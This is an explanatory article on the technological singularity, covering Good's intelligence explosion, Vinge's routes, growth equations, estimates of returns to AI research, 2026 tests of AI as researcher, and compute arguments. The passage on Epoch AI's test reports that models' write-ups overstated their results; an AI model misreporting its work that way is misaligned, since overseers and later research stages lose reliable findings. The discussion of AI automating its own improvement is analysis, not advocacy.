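# Technological singularity: strong AI, sudden compute growth and radical robotics as separate causes, and what each would do to society

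## What a technological singularity is, and which causes have been proposed

A technological singularity is a proposed period in which technology changes so fast that existing institutions and forecasts stop working. The name comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function loses its usual regularity, as 1/x does at zero. Writers on the subject mostly agree on how fast the change would be, but they propose different causes. Some expect it to come from machines that outthink people and improve their own design, some from a sudden abundance of computing power, and some from machines that can build more machines. Machine intelligence currently gets most of the attention. According to Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* (2026), the heads of the big AI companies warn that self-improving machines are within reach.

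### From von Neumann to Vinge

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through Stanislaw Ulam's 1958 obituary, *John von Neumann*. Ulam recalled a conversation between the two mathematicians about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs as people know them could not continue. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function has no limit, finite or infinite. Ulam did not record which of them chose the phrase. He also did not name a cause. His sentence mentions technology and "the mode of human life", but not computers or intelligence.

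One proposed cause is a machine that can design a better machine. The statistician Irving John Good (1962) imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at greater expense, one with that of a baby, and then one with that of a baby Newton. People could educate this last machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Science would then develop explosively. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) gave the process its lasting name, an "intelligence explosion". He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but declined to guess how later ones would work, since machines would design them. A timeline by Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, dates Good's version of the idea to 1959 and quotes Alan Turing saying in 1951 that thinking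 machines "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers".

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, brought the two strands together at a NASA symposium in March 1993. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, listed four ways in which technology might produce an intelligence greater than the human:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent
- large computer networks that, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhumanly intelligent entity
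- interfaces between people and computers so intimate that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent
- biological science that improves the natural human intellect

The computer, network and interface routes all depend on better hardware, and Vinge based much of his confidence on the steady improvement of hardware over the preceding decades. A reprint of Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) adds that the biological route also depends on hardware, though indirectly. Every route therefore needs computing power, but Vinge does not list it as a separate cause.

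### Three meanings that writers confuse

Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* lists nine meanings of "singularity" in the literature: accelerating change, self-improving technology, an intelligence explosion, the emergence of superintelligence, a point beyond which prediction fails, a transition to new forms of organisation, a crisis of growing complexity, an inflexion point after which growth slows, and progress that becomes infinite in a finite time. Few people, if any, think the last is plausible. Most uses fall into three groups: accelerating change, the limit to prediction, and the intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. Authors often mix these meanings, and Vinge's essay contains all three.

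Accelerating change is a claim about a historical trend, and its best-known defender is the inventor Ray Kurzweil. It rests on long series of dates and quantities, which are weaker evidence than they look. The forecaster Theodore Modis fitted an S-shaped curve to turning points in the history of the universe and concluded that we are about halfway along it, where change stops accelerating and begins to slow. Kurzweil replotted the same data and concluded that the rate of major shifts doubles every decade. Sandberg warns that people remember recent events better, find them more dramatic, and can easily pick data points that suit their argument.

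The limit to prediction concerns what observers can know, and it can arise without intelligent machines. One model that Sandberg reviews contains only supply, demand and a price that adjusts in rounds. For some supply and demand curves, the price moves chaotically, so small errors in the starting figures grow exponentially and forecasts eventually become useless. By contrast, a quantity that doubles every year without fail changes very fast but is perfectly predictable. Vinge wrote that science-fiction authors felt "an opaque wall across the future", but he evidently thought some speculation was possible, since he spent several pages on what might lie behind it, including human extinction and immortality.

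An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which smarter systems improve themselves and the improved systems do it again. Sandberg observes that historical data can probably neither support nor refute it, because the loop starts with a machine that the historical record does not contain. A century of smooth growth in patents or computer speeds is therefore little evidence for or against Good's argument.

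Superior machines could arrive suddenly even if progress did not accelerate. Suppose machine ability rises by the same amount each year from a very low start, while human ability stays fixed. Observers notice little for a long time because they are poor at distinguishing levels of ability below the human range. Then the machines cross the fairly narrow human range and keep improving at the same pace.

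### Linear, exponential and faster-than-exponential growth

Arguments about singularities depend on the doubling time, the time a growing quantity takes to double. For example, three quantities might all start at size 1 and take twenty years to double for the first time.

| Type of growth | Years from 1 to 2 | From 2 to 4 | From 4 to 8 | From 8 to 16 | Years in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: the same amount each year | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 |
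| Exponential: the same percentage each year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| Faster than exponential: a percentage that rises in proportion to size | 20 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 37.5 |

All three rows of the table follow the equation dX/dt = g·X^φ, where X is the growing quantity, g is a constant, and φ measures how strongly the current size of X feeds further growth. Growth is linear when φ = 0 and exponential when φ = 1. For any φ above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. The bottom row has φ = 2.

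An economy that reinvests all its output at constant efficiency grows exponentially. For the doubling time to shrink, something must also raise efficiency, and the usual candidate is knowledge. In a model by the economist Michael Kremer, which Sandberg summarises, more people have more ideas and better technology feeds more people, so the number of people added each year is proportional to the square of the population. This feedback does not involve computers. Kremer found that the growth rate of population, meaning the percentage added each year, had been roughly proportional to population for much of history.

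### What an infinity in the equation means

In the bottom row the intervals are 20, 10, 5 and 2.5 years, and however many more follow, they never add up to more than 40. Dividing dX/dt = g·X² by X² and integrating gives 1/X = 1/X₀ − g·t, where X₀ is the starting size. The right-hand side falls steadily until it reaches zero at t = 1/(g·X₀), and as 1/X approaches zero, X grows without limit. Growth that becomes infinite at a definite date in the equation is called a finite-time singularity. Teaching material from the Mathematical Association of America gives the same derivation for every power above one, with the population becoming infinite at a definite date, "or would if the growth pattern continues".

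In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population covering two thousand years, and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The precision was partly a joke. Südostschweiz's *Weltuntergang am 13. November 2026?* (2026) notes that the date carried an uncertainty of about five and a half years, and Hindustan Times reports that von Foerster chose the 13th partly because it was his birthday. When the day passed, roughly 8.3 billion people were alive, according to *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026* from the Slovenian outlet 24ur.

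During the 1970s and 1980s, the curve predicted world population better than many demographers' projections did. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), the real population fell behind the curve only around 1993, though Sandberg dates the divergence to 1970. The growth rate had already peaked in the early 1960s, so the pattern broke almost as soon as the paper was published, but the change took decades to show in the total population. The pattern broke because birth rates fell, which the equation had no term for, long before crowding could have forced people to have fewer children.

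The infinity marked the limit of the model's usefulness, and the model stopped working well before reaching it. Sandberg compares this with Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity, which also contain points where quantities become infinite. Those infinities mark the limits of the theories without discrediting them elsewhere. He argues that nobody should expect a literal infinity, because growth that needs material resources must eventually slow. Even a civilisation that expands at the speed of light reaches a volume of space that grows only with the cube of time. He also criticises some economists for ruling out in advance any equation that reaches infinity. A model can describe the next few decades correctly without holding for ever, and it should be judged by how well it fits the past and present.

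The infinity also matters little because whether an equation has one can depend on a detail that no data could settle. If knowledge, X, grows at the rate (1 + log X)·X, it rises very fast but stays finite at every date. If the logarithm is squared, knowledge becomes infinite in finite time, but society would be in much the same trouble in both cases.

A model of city growth, also in Sandberg's survey, suggests what might happen instead of growth reaching infinity. Larger cities produce more wealth per person, so growth speeds up until resources run short. The city then collapses unless an innovation resets the limits. Each cycle is shorter than the last, so innovations have to arrive ever faster. Institutions could fail to keep up with that pace while every quantity in the model was still quite modest.

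### Three causes, and what each makes abundant first

The proposed causes differ in which input to the economy stops being scarce first: intellectual work, calculation or physical work. With strong AI, software matches or exceeds people at essentially all intellectual work, and because software is easy to copy, the supply of trained people no longer limits research, design or management. With a sudden growth in compute (computing power), machines can perform vastly more calculations than before, even if no one knows how to use them to produce strong AI. If the software for strong AI is developed later, a large stock of computers will already be available to run it, a situation AI researchers call a hardware overhang. With radical robotics, robots and automated factories can do all physical work, including making more robots and factories, though people could still do all the design. The resulting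 rapid growth in physical output is called an industrial explosion.

A model by the roboticist Hans Moravec, again as Sandberg reports it, shows why strong AI is separate from abundant compute. Moravec assumed that each step in knowledge multiplies computer speed by a constant factor. The model compares two cases with identical machines that differ only in who does the research. If a fixed number of unaided people produce the knowledge, it accumulates linearly and computer speed grows exponentially, much as it did for decades. If the computers produce the knowledge themselves, at a rate proportional to their speed, the result is a finite-time singularity, in which computer speed grows without limit before a finite date.

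"Strong AI" has two senses. The philosopher John Searle used the term for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer really is a mind, with understanding of its own, rather than a useful tool for studying minds. Forecasters and economists use it for a level of performance, as does the definition above. If Searle is right, his objections count against conscious machines but not against an intelligence explosion, because a program that designs a better chip has designed it whether or not the program is conscious. Vinge, who wrote of machines that are "awake", did count Searle's objections among the reasons why a singularity might never come.

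Vinge also distinguished weak superhumanity, a mind of human quality that runs much faster than a person's, from strong superhumanity, a mind that thinks in ways no person could. He suggested that a dog's mind run at very high speed might never produce a human insight. More compute can make a mind faster, but it is less clear that it can improve the quality of its thinking.

The other routes in the literature are related to these causes. Brain emulation would produce strong AI by simulating a human brain in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour, which needs a great deal of compute. Human enhancement, through biology or close links with computers, also adds intellectual work first, but more slowly, because enhanced people still have to grow up, while factories can build computers on demand. Networks of people and machines add intellectual work by combining existing minds, and count as a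 separate cause only if they can do more than their members could on their own.

### Why the cause matters

Vinge would not have called most of this a singularity. "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", he wrote, and without it the world would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". In his scenario, engineers might fail to automate hardware design and performance would level off, leaving people with very powerful computers but no superhuman intelligence. He thought this would probably seem like a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress.

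Other writers define a singularity by the change itself, whatever causes it. The economist Robin Hanson modelled estimates of world output over two million years as three successive periods of steady exponential growth, based on hunting, farming and industry. In Sandberg's account, output doubled every 224,000 years in the first period, every 909 years in the second and every 6.3 years in the third, and each transition took less time than one doubling in the period before it. By this definition, two singularities have already happened, and neither required greater-than-human intelligence. The smoothly accelerating curve of the population models fitted Hanson's figures less well than separate steps did.

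Vinge's definition rules out radical robotics as a cause, whatever the evidence, because a world of self-building factories with ordinary human engineers could double its output every month and still not qualify. The broader definition allows robotics as a possible cause and draws attention to what remains scarce. If thinking becomes cheap first, factories, land and skilled manual labour hold their value for a time. If physical work becomes cheap first, people who can design things worth building have the advantage. A sudden growth in compute favours the owners of the computers, provided that someone has software that can use them.

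## Strong AI: machines that improve their own design

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion begins with an ultraintelligent machine, which he defined as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than any person could. If people had designed it, it could therefore design a machine better than itself, and its successor could do the same. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

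The definition guarantees that a better machine is possible. But an intelligence explosion also requires the next machine to be much better and to arrive quickly, and neither follows from the definition.

### Chalmers's three premises

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) restated the argument as a set of premises, so that a critic has to choose one to reject. He defines AI as a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, AI+ as a machine more intelligent than any person, and AI++ as a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

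1. There will be AI, within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades.

Every premise in Chalmers's argument includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban, or a machine that has no motivation to create a successor. Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle to a singularity was a lack of motivation or active prevention.

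Chalmers gave two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, and engineers will eventually be able to emulate it. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to do it faster. The premise looks much more plausible now than it did in 2010, when Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades.

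The second premise depends on how people first build AI. Some methods of making an intelligent system, such as biological reproduction and brain emulation, offer no obvious way to make a more intelligent one. Copying a brain more faithfully, for example, does not make it more intelligent. But engineers can nearly always improve ordinary programs and learning algorithms.

The third premise is Good's argument. It needs what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose people design a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves, that machine designs one 10% more intelligent again, and so on. Intelligence then increases a hundredfold in 49 generations. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, even an endless series of machines ends up only about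 21% more intelligent than people.

Chalmers defended the thesis by suggesting that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person is fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) replied that this is a single observation from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. The example also confuses intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and designed no computers. Thorstad seems right about this. We would need to measure rates to know whether returns hold up over many generations.

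Chalmers also showed that the argument does not require a general measure of intelligence, which many psychologists doubt exists. It requires one capacity that improves itself and a second that people care about and that rises with the first. Recent work uses the ability to do AI research as the self-improving capacity, which makes the rates easier to estimate.

### The software loop

Software here means everything that determines what an AI system can do apart from its chips: training algorithms, training data, fine-tuning after the main training run, and ways of using compute while the system works. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, describe a loop in which AI improves this software on a fixed stock of chips:

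1. AI systems take over the research and engineering that a laboratory's staff now do.
2. They find ways to get the same ability from less compute, or more ability from the same compute.
3. The laboratory trains a new model with these methods. This takes about three months and is the main delay in the loop, although improvements made after training take much less time.
4. The new model runs on the same chips, where it supplies more researchers, or better ones, for the next round.

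They expect this loop to start before the loops that depend on better chips or more chip factories, because the work is entirely virtual and the laboratories can generate the training data they need and know their own workflows.

AI models already do some of the work of improving AI models. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* (2026) describes a model that carried out the later stages of another model's training from fairly vague instructions. According to the same article, Anthropic said in June 2026 that people made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction in the work it had handed to its model Claude, but that no AI system could yet design its own successor without human help. These are companies' accounts of their own work, and they don't show how much faster the research goes as a result.

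### When the loop accelerates

Let A be the quality of the software, measured by how much useful AI work each chip can do, and let C be the cumulative research effort that has gone into it. With both starting at 1, a simple model is

A = C^r

where r is the returns to research: how many times A doubles for each doubling of C. If r is 2, doubling the total effort ever spent makes the software four times as good.

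With a fixed number of human researchers, C grows by the same amount each year. Each doubling of C then takes twice as long as the last, so progress slows down whatever the value of r. With AI researchers, better software means more research. If software that is twice as good lets the same chips run twice as many researchers, then

dC/dt = k·A

where k is a constant. Differentiating A = C^r gives dA/dt = r·C^(r−1)·k·A. Dividing by A gives the growth rate, r·k·C^(r−1), and since C = A^(1/r),

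growth rate of A = r·k·A^(1−1/r)

The exponent is positive when r is above 1, so the growth rate rises as the software improves. At r = 1 the growth rate is constant. Below 1 it falls, because each improvement increases the difficulty of finding the next one more than it increases the research effort. In the general growth equation dX/dt = g·X^φ, the loop has φ = 2 − 1/r, so any r above 1 produces a finite-time singularity in theory.

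Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(1−1/r), and so multiplies the doubling time by 2^(1/r−1).

| Returns to research, r | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Time for a thousandfold improvement if the first doubling takes six months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 27 years |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3.1 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.7 years |

At r = 1.2, the doubling time halves only after six doublings, when the software is 64 times as good, whereas at r = 2 it halves after two. If r is only slightly above 1, the explosion would therefore look much like steady exponential growth for the first couple of years.

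In the row for r = 1.2, the doubling time falls to three months, the length of a training run, after a little over two years. To go much faster, the AI researchers would have to shorten the training runs or rely on improvements that do not need one. So the model probably fails well before it reaches infinity, as von Foerster's population curve did.

The threshold at r = 1 also matters less than it appears to. If replacing human researchers with AI made progress ten times faster overnight, institutions could be in serious trouble even if progress slowed from then on. Davidson and colleagues would also count that as an intelligence explosion if the resulting progress was very fast.

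### What the estimates of r rest on

If software quality and research effort both grow at steady rates, r is the first rate divided by the second. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, used historical data from several areas of software and got values between 0.8 and 3.5. Davidson and Houlden (2025) started from efficiency gains, adjusted for other kinds of AI progress and various other factors, and estimated 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Each doubling takes 2.8 times as long as the last at the bottom of that range and about 0.6 times as long at the top. Based on this evidence, Davidson and colleagues estimate about a 50% chance that the software loop alone would accelerate, leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation.

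Both growth rates are hard to measure. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects published estimates, which vary widely. One is that training efficiency improves threefold a year. Two others, which cover the whole process of making a model, are 3.5-fold and tenfold. A fourth is 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and only 1.5-fold for small ones. Uncertainty about the training compute of models released since 2024 affects any recent estimate. As for effort, staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year and the stock of chips about 3.3-fold, but no one outside the laboratories knows how much compute goes into running AI systems that do research.

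The estimate of r depends on the growth rates assumed for efficiency and research effort. Threefold efficiency growth gives an r of about 1.6 if effort doubled each year, and 0.9 if effort grew as fast as the stock of chips. Tenfold efficiency growth gives an r between 1.9 and 3.3. All of these values describe a period in which people did most of the research and had more chips every year. The value might well be different for AI researchers working with a fixed stock of chips.

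There is also a hidden assumption in the derivation. It took for granted that software twice as efficient produces twice the research effort. Cunningham and colleagues split this step in two, so that their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration has three factors:

r × (response of research effort to AI ability) × (response of AI ability to software efficiency) > 1

Each response is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. With an r of 1.2, the loop would still slow down if the product of the other two factors was less than 0.83.

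Cunningham and colleagues estimated the strength of the whole loop using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one score. The loop would sustain itself if each additional point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Based on AI engineers' reports of how much the tools speed them up, they estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, and think it has been rising. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is much more pessimistic, calculating that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

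These two assessments differ enough to be a reason for caution. Raising 9% to the required 15% means making the loop about 1.7 times as strong, which a few years of better models might achieve, but a tenfold shortfall would be much harder to close. The 9% also describes AI systems that assist people. If no research tasks needed a person any more, research effort could suddenly respond much more strongly to AI ability, and we couldn't tell how much more from earlier measurements.

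### Thorstad's objections and the replies to them

Thorstad argues against a strong version of the singularity hypothesis, in which the growth of machine intelligence keeps accelerating until machines are several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He accepts that AI may approach human intelligence but doubts the growth that is supposed to follow, and he thinks a claim this unusual needs correspondingly strong evidence.

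Thorstad's best-known objection is that ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting anything back, so that the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs, and by the 2000s it produced less than one. Semiconductor research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years only because the industry spent vastly more on research. Thorstad adds that AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty, because the problems get harder no matter who works on them.

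All of this can be true while r is well above 1, because r already includes the growing difficulty. In semiconductors, the effort needed to double the transistor count rose eighteenfold over 43 years, or about 4.2 doublings, while the count itself doubled about 21 times. That is roughly five doublings of output for each doubling of input, which is also the figure Davidson and colleagues give for the computing power a dollar buys. So if the chips had been doing the research, the history Thorstad cites as a warning would easily have satisfied the condition for acceleration.

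But this reply assumes that r stays constant. r should fall as the pond empties, and Thorstad is right that it has plenty of time to fall during a process meant to run through many orders of magnitude. Chalmers gave a more modest answer to diminishing returns, which was that a limited gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would still have some of the effects of an explosion.

Bottlenecks are another worry. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Thorstad concludes that one component that is hard to speed up is enough to slow self-improvement. That seems correct, though a tenfold acceleration would still compress a decade of AI progress into a year, and many institutions would fail to keep up. Bottlenecks are more likely to limit how far self-improvement goes than to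 prevent it from starting. A laboratory would also move its effort to whatever was holding it back, which would help if the obstacle were a badly written program but not if it were an experiment that takes a month.

Thorstad's argument from physical limits relies mostly on hardware. Transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom, circuits overheat, and new factories cost billions of dollars. None of this directly restricts the software loop, which uses chips that already exist. A limit on how efficient software can be could stop the loop, but nobody knows where that limit lies. Davidson and colleagues estimate that software could improve by about 13 orders of magnitude before reaching it. Going by recent experience, that would equal about four jumps as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, two generations of OpenAI's language models. The estimate is very rough, but large changes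 would still be possible even if it were too high by several orders of magnitude.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the inputs that produce it. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, exponential growth in compute brought only linear gains in performance. If intelligence had grown as fast as hardware improved, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, which few people would claim. This is a serious problem for Chalmers's version, which needs each machine to be more intelligent than the last by a constant proportion, but less so for the software loop, which can grow by running more copies of the same researcher. It is uncertain, however, whether a million competent researchers can replace one brilliant one, and a loop that only adds copies may run out of problems that more copies can solve.

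### Whether scarce compute for experiments stops the loop

AI researchers need to test their ideas by training models, which requires chips. By one estimate, only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to the final training runs of released models, while the other 90% went to experiments. If a laboratory had a million AI researchers but a fixed number of chips, most of the researchers might have to wait to run their experiments.

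How serious this is depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Suppose research effort equals L^a·E^(1−a), where L is the labour of AI researchers, E is the compute for experiments, and a is the weight of labour. If E is fixed and L is proportional to A, effort grows as A^a and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(a−1/r), so progress accelerates only if a·r is greater than 1. At r = 1.2, a would have to exceed 0.83. In a competitive market, a would equal labour's share of spending, and one estimate puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of training models. If a is one third, r would have to exceed 3, which is close to the top of the published ranges.

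That formula falls between two extremes. If extra researchers are useless without extra chips, the loop stops as soon as every chip is busy. If careful reasoning can replace most experiments, scarce compute hardly matters. Economists have tried to measure which is closer to the truth using changes in the relative price of researchers and compute, but Cunningham and colleagues report that the results were inconclusive.

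Those who expect the loop to keep going can reasonably reply that more efficient software also reduces the compute needed for experiments, because a model of a given ability takes less compute to train. Then E, measured in useful experiments, grows along with A, and the original condition of r above 1 applies again. But a method that works in a small model may do little in a large one. The estimates quoted above, 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest, suggest that much of the progress depends on scale. To the extent that it does, researchers still need large experiments, which continue to require a lot of compute.

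The other way to get around the shortage is to choose experiments better. A researcher who needs half as many experiments to get the same result can do as much as if the laboratory had twice as many chips.

### AI as a researcher: the tests of 2026

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this skill directly in *TasteVal*. They call it experimental taste, the ability to design experiments for a given research problem and draw the right conclusions from them. Their test has eight unpublished tasks from AI research, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. The system being tested describes each experiment in words, and a separate agent writes the code, runs it and reports back. Every run uses the same agent, so the system's own programming skill doesn't affect its score. Each attempt has 40 hours on a single H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, and 120 hours in all.

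For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts had the same coding agent and limits, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for that task.

The main measure is how much compute the experts needed to reach a given score, divided by how much the model needed. Among the 20 models tested, the best was Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, at 2.3 times the experts' efficiency. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because results differed so much from task to task. GPT-4 reached 0.03 times the experts' efficiency in 2023. The efficiency of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282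 on average, compared with $9,123 for an attempt by an expert.

The models' final scores rose much more slowly, doubling relative to the experts' scores every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no sign of acceleration. Both trends can hold because scores flatten out as a run goes on, so a slightly better researcher reaches the experts' level far sooner but ends up only a little above it. The efficiency trend is the relevant one for the dispute over scarce compute, while the slower trend is probably more relevant to whether AI can take research further than people would have taken it.

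Jaffe and Sherburn also checked whether the models had new ideas by using an AI system to sort 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. The categories ranged from tuning a known recipe, through combining or modifying published components, to inventing a new one. No submission from the models or the human experts counted as invented, so the tasks may leave little room for invention. The models were also worse than the best experts at judging whether a result was significant. In the strongest human attempts, the experts began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, which Claude Fable 5.1 rarely did.

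The tasks are easier than most research because the researcher gets a quick, reliable score for each experiment. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score in four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance.

Cunningham and colleagues left taste out of their calculation of the loop, and Jaffe and Sherburn added it. Since December 2025, each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index has been associated with a 15% rise in the effective amount of experimental compute. If this also holds in the laboratories, and AI directs all the research, progress sustains itself for most of the parameter values that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. If a third of the spending still goes to human researchers, progress sustains itself only for the more favourable values, and not at all once experiments take more than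 about 30% of the budget. They may well take more than that already, given how much compute they use. On this calculation, then, self-sustaining progress comes close to requiring full automation. Jaffe and Sherburn call the calculation a naive extrapolation from small, tidy tasks to research that runs on thousands of chips.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder kind of test, in which Epoch AI asked models to invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen. The human technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, lets an AI system teach itself from its earlier mistakes. With thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, the best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement. The models' write-ups made the results sound better than they were, which would be a serious defect in a loop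 where each generation relies on the findings of the last.

A published technique is a demanding standard, however, because it was picked out after it had succeeded. Most human researchers with the same budget would presumably not have found it either. The test shows that these models could not reliably produce a good new method on request, but it does not compare them with a typical researcher who tries.

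Another group of researchers gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, along with six days and a $3,000 budget for running the models. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* (2026), the researchers who had written the papers then graded the results as conference reviewers and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents read the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote up the results without help. But they had trouble deciding which hypothesis deserved the computing time and recognising when an approach had failed, and neither spent half of its money. Two papers are a small sample, and each grader had written a competing answer to the question, but the weaknesses they describe match the other evidence. When Prime Intellect had several models compete to improve a training procedure,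 none came up with a fundamentally new method. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes a similar project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in which the improvements were changes such as adjusting the constants of a standard algorithm.

In late 2026, then, AI matched or beat experts at improving a number that a computer could check quickly, and did much worse when it had to decide what was worth trying. Cunningham and colleagues have a model of where such an imbalance leads. Suppose the efficiency A of an AI system depends on two components, whose costs add up:

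1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

AI can improve only the second component, perhaps because its results are easy to verify. At first, progress accelerates. But as A₂ grows, the second component's share of the resources used shrinks towards zero, and A approaches A₁. If the two components use equal resources at the start, even unlimited progress on the second only doubles overall efficiency. The explosion is therefore brief unless AI also learns to improve the first component.

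## A sudden growth in computing power

The software loop runs on chips that a laboratory already has. Other arguments for a singularity start from the chips themselves, and they make three separate claims:

- Cheap hardware will bring strong AI, because once enough compute is affordable, someone will write the software to use it.
- Spare hardware will make the arrival of strong AI abrupt, because many copies can start work at once.
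- AI will design and build more and better chips, which will run more AI.

One can accept any one of these and reject the others. For example, strong AI might need an insight that no amount of hardware can supply, and still arrive abruptly once someone has that insight.

### Whether cheap hardware brings strong AI

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, set out what they call the hardware argument, which they trace to Moravec, Vinge and the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. The argument is that continued exponential improvement will make processing power greater than the human brain's inexpensive within several decades, and that programmers will then probably develop human-level software within two more decades. Human-level AI would therefore probably exist before 2060. Vinge, in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (2005), argues more briefly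 that if computers keep improving exponentially for a few more decades, the "killer app" will be creativity and intellect beyond those of present-day people.

The weak step in the argument is the inference from better hardware to better software. Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a summary of the same work, credits better hardware with large improvements in chess, text processing and computer vision, but notes that better software often brought larger ones. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of computer scientists twentyfold, without an equally radical gain in machine intelligence. Shulman and Sandberg suspected that the obstacle was work that has to be done in sequence. New algorithms need rare insights, and they need experiments whose results researchers must see before planning the next ones, so ten thousand people probably can't do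 in one year what a thousand could do in ten.

Evidence since 2010 supports the hardware argument better than earlier evidence did. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives a simplified recipe for modern AI: build a large computer, use it to pretrain a model (train it to predict a very large body of text and other data), then apply further techniques to bring out particular abilities. With this recipe, more compute produces a better model without a new insight at each step, and Epoch AI credits a massive growth in compute with driving AI progress since 2020. But people first had to find the recipe, so its success shows that more hardware can increase ability once someone has software that uses it well, which is a weaker claim than the hardware argument.

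### How much of the progress came from algorithms

In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, discussed the balance between hardware and software in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before any later training. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

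Kaplan attributed most of the growth in ability over the past few years to algorithmic progress. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) also reports the judgement that a developer that put no limits on the speed of its research might stay at the frontier without any training run above 10^26 operations. Kaplan still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. The two statements are compatible, because a laboratory can use little compute for the final run and a great deal for the experiments that led to it.

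backslashN (2026) relayed a clarification in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. "Most" still allows exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov noted in a reply that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more than 10^26 operations.

Kaplan's data also show that ability can change considerably without better pretraining. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had the same pretraining loss but scored about 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 model, yet scored 137 against o3's 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which also uses compute, so algorithms don't account for the whole gain.

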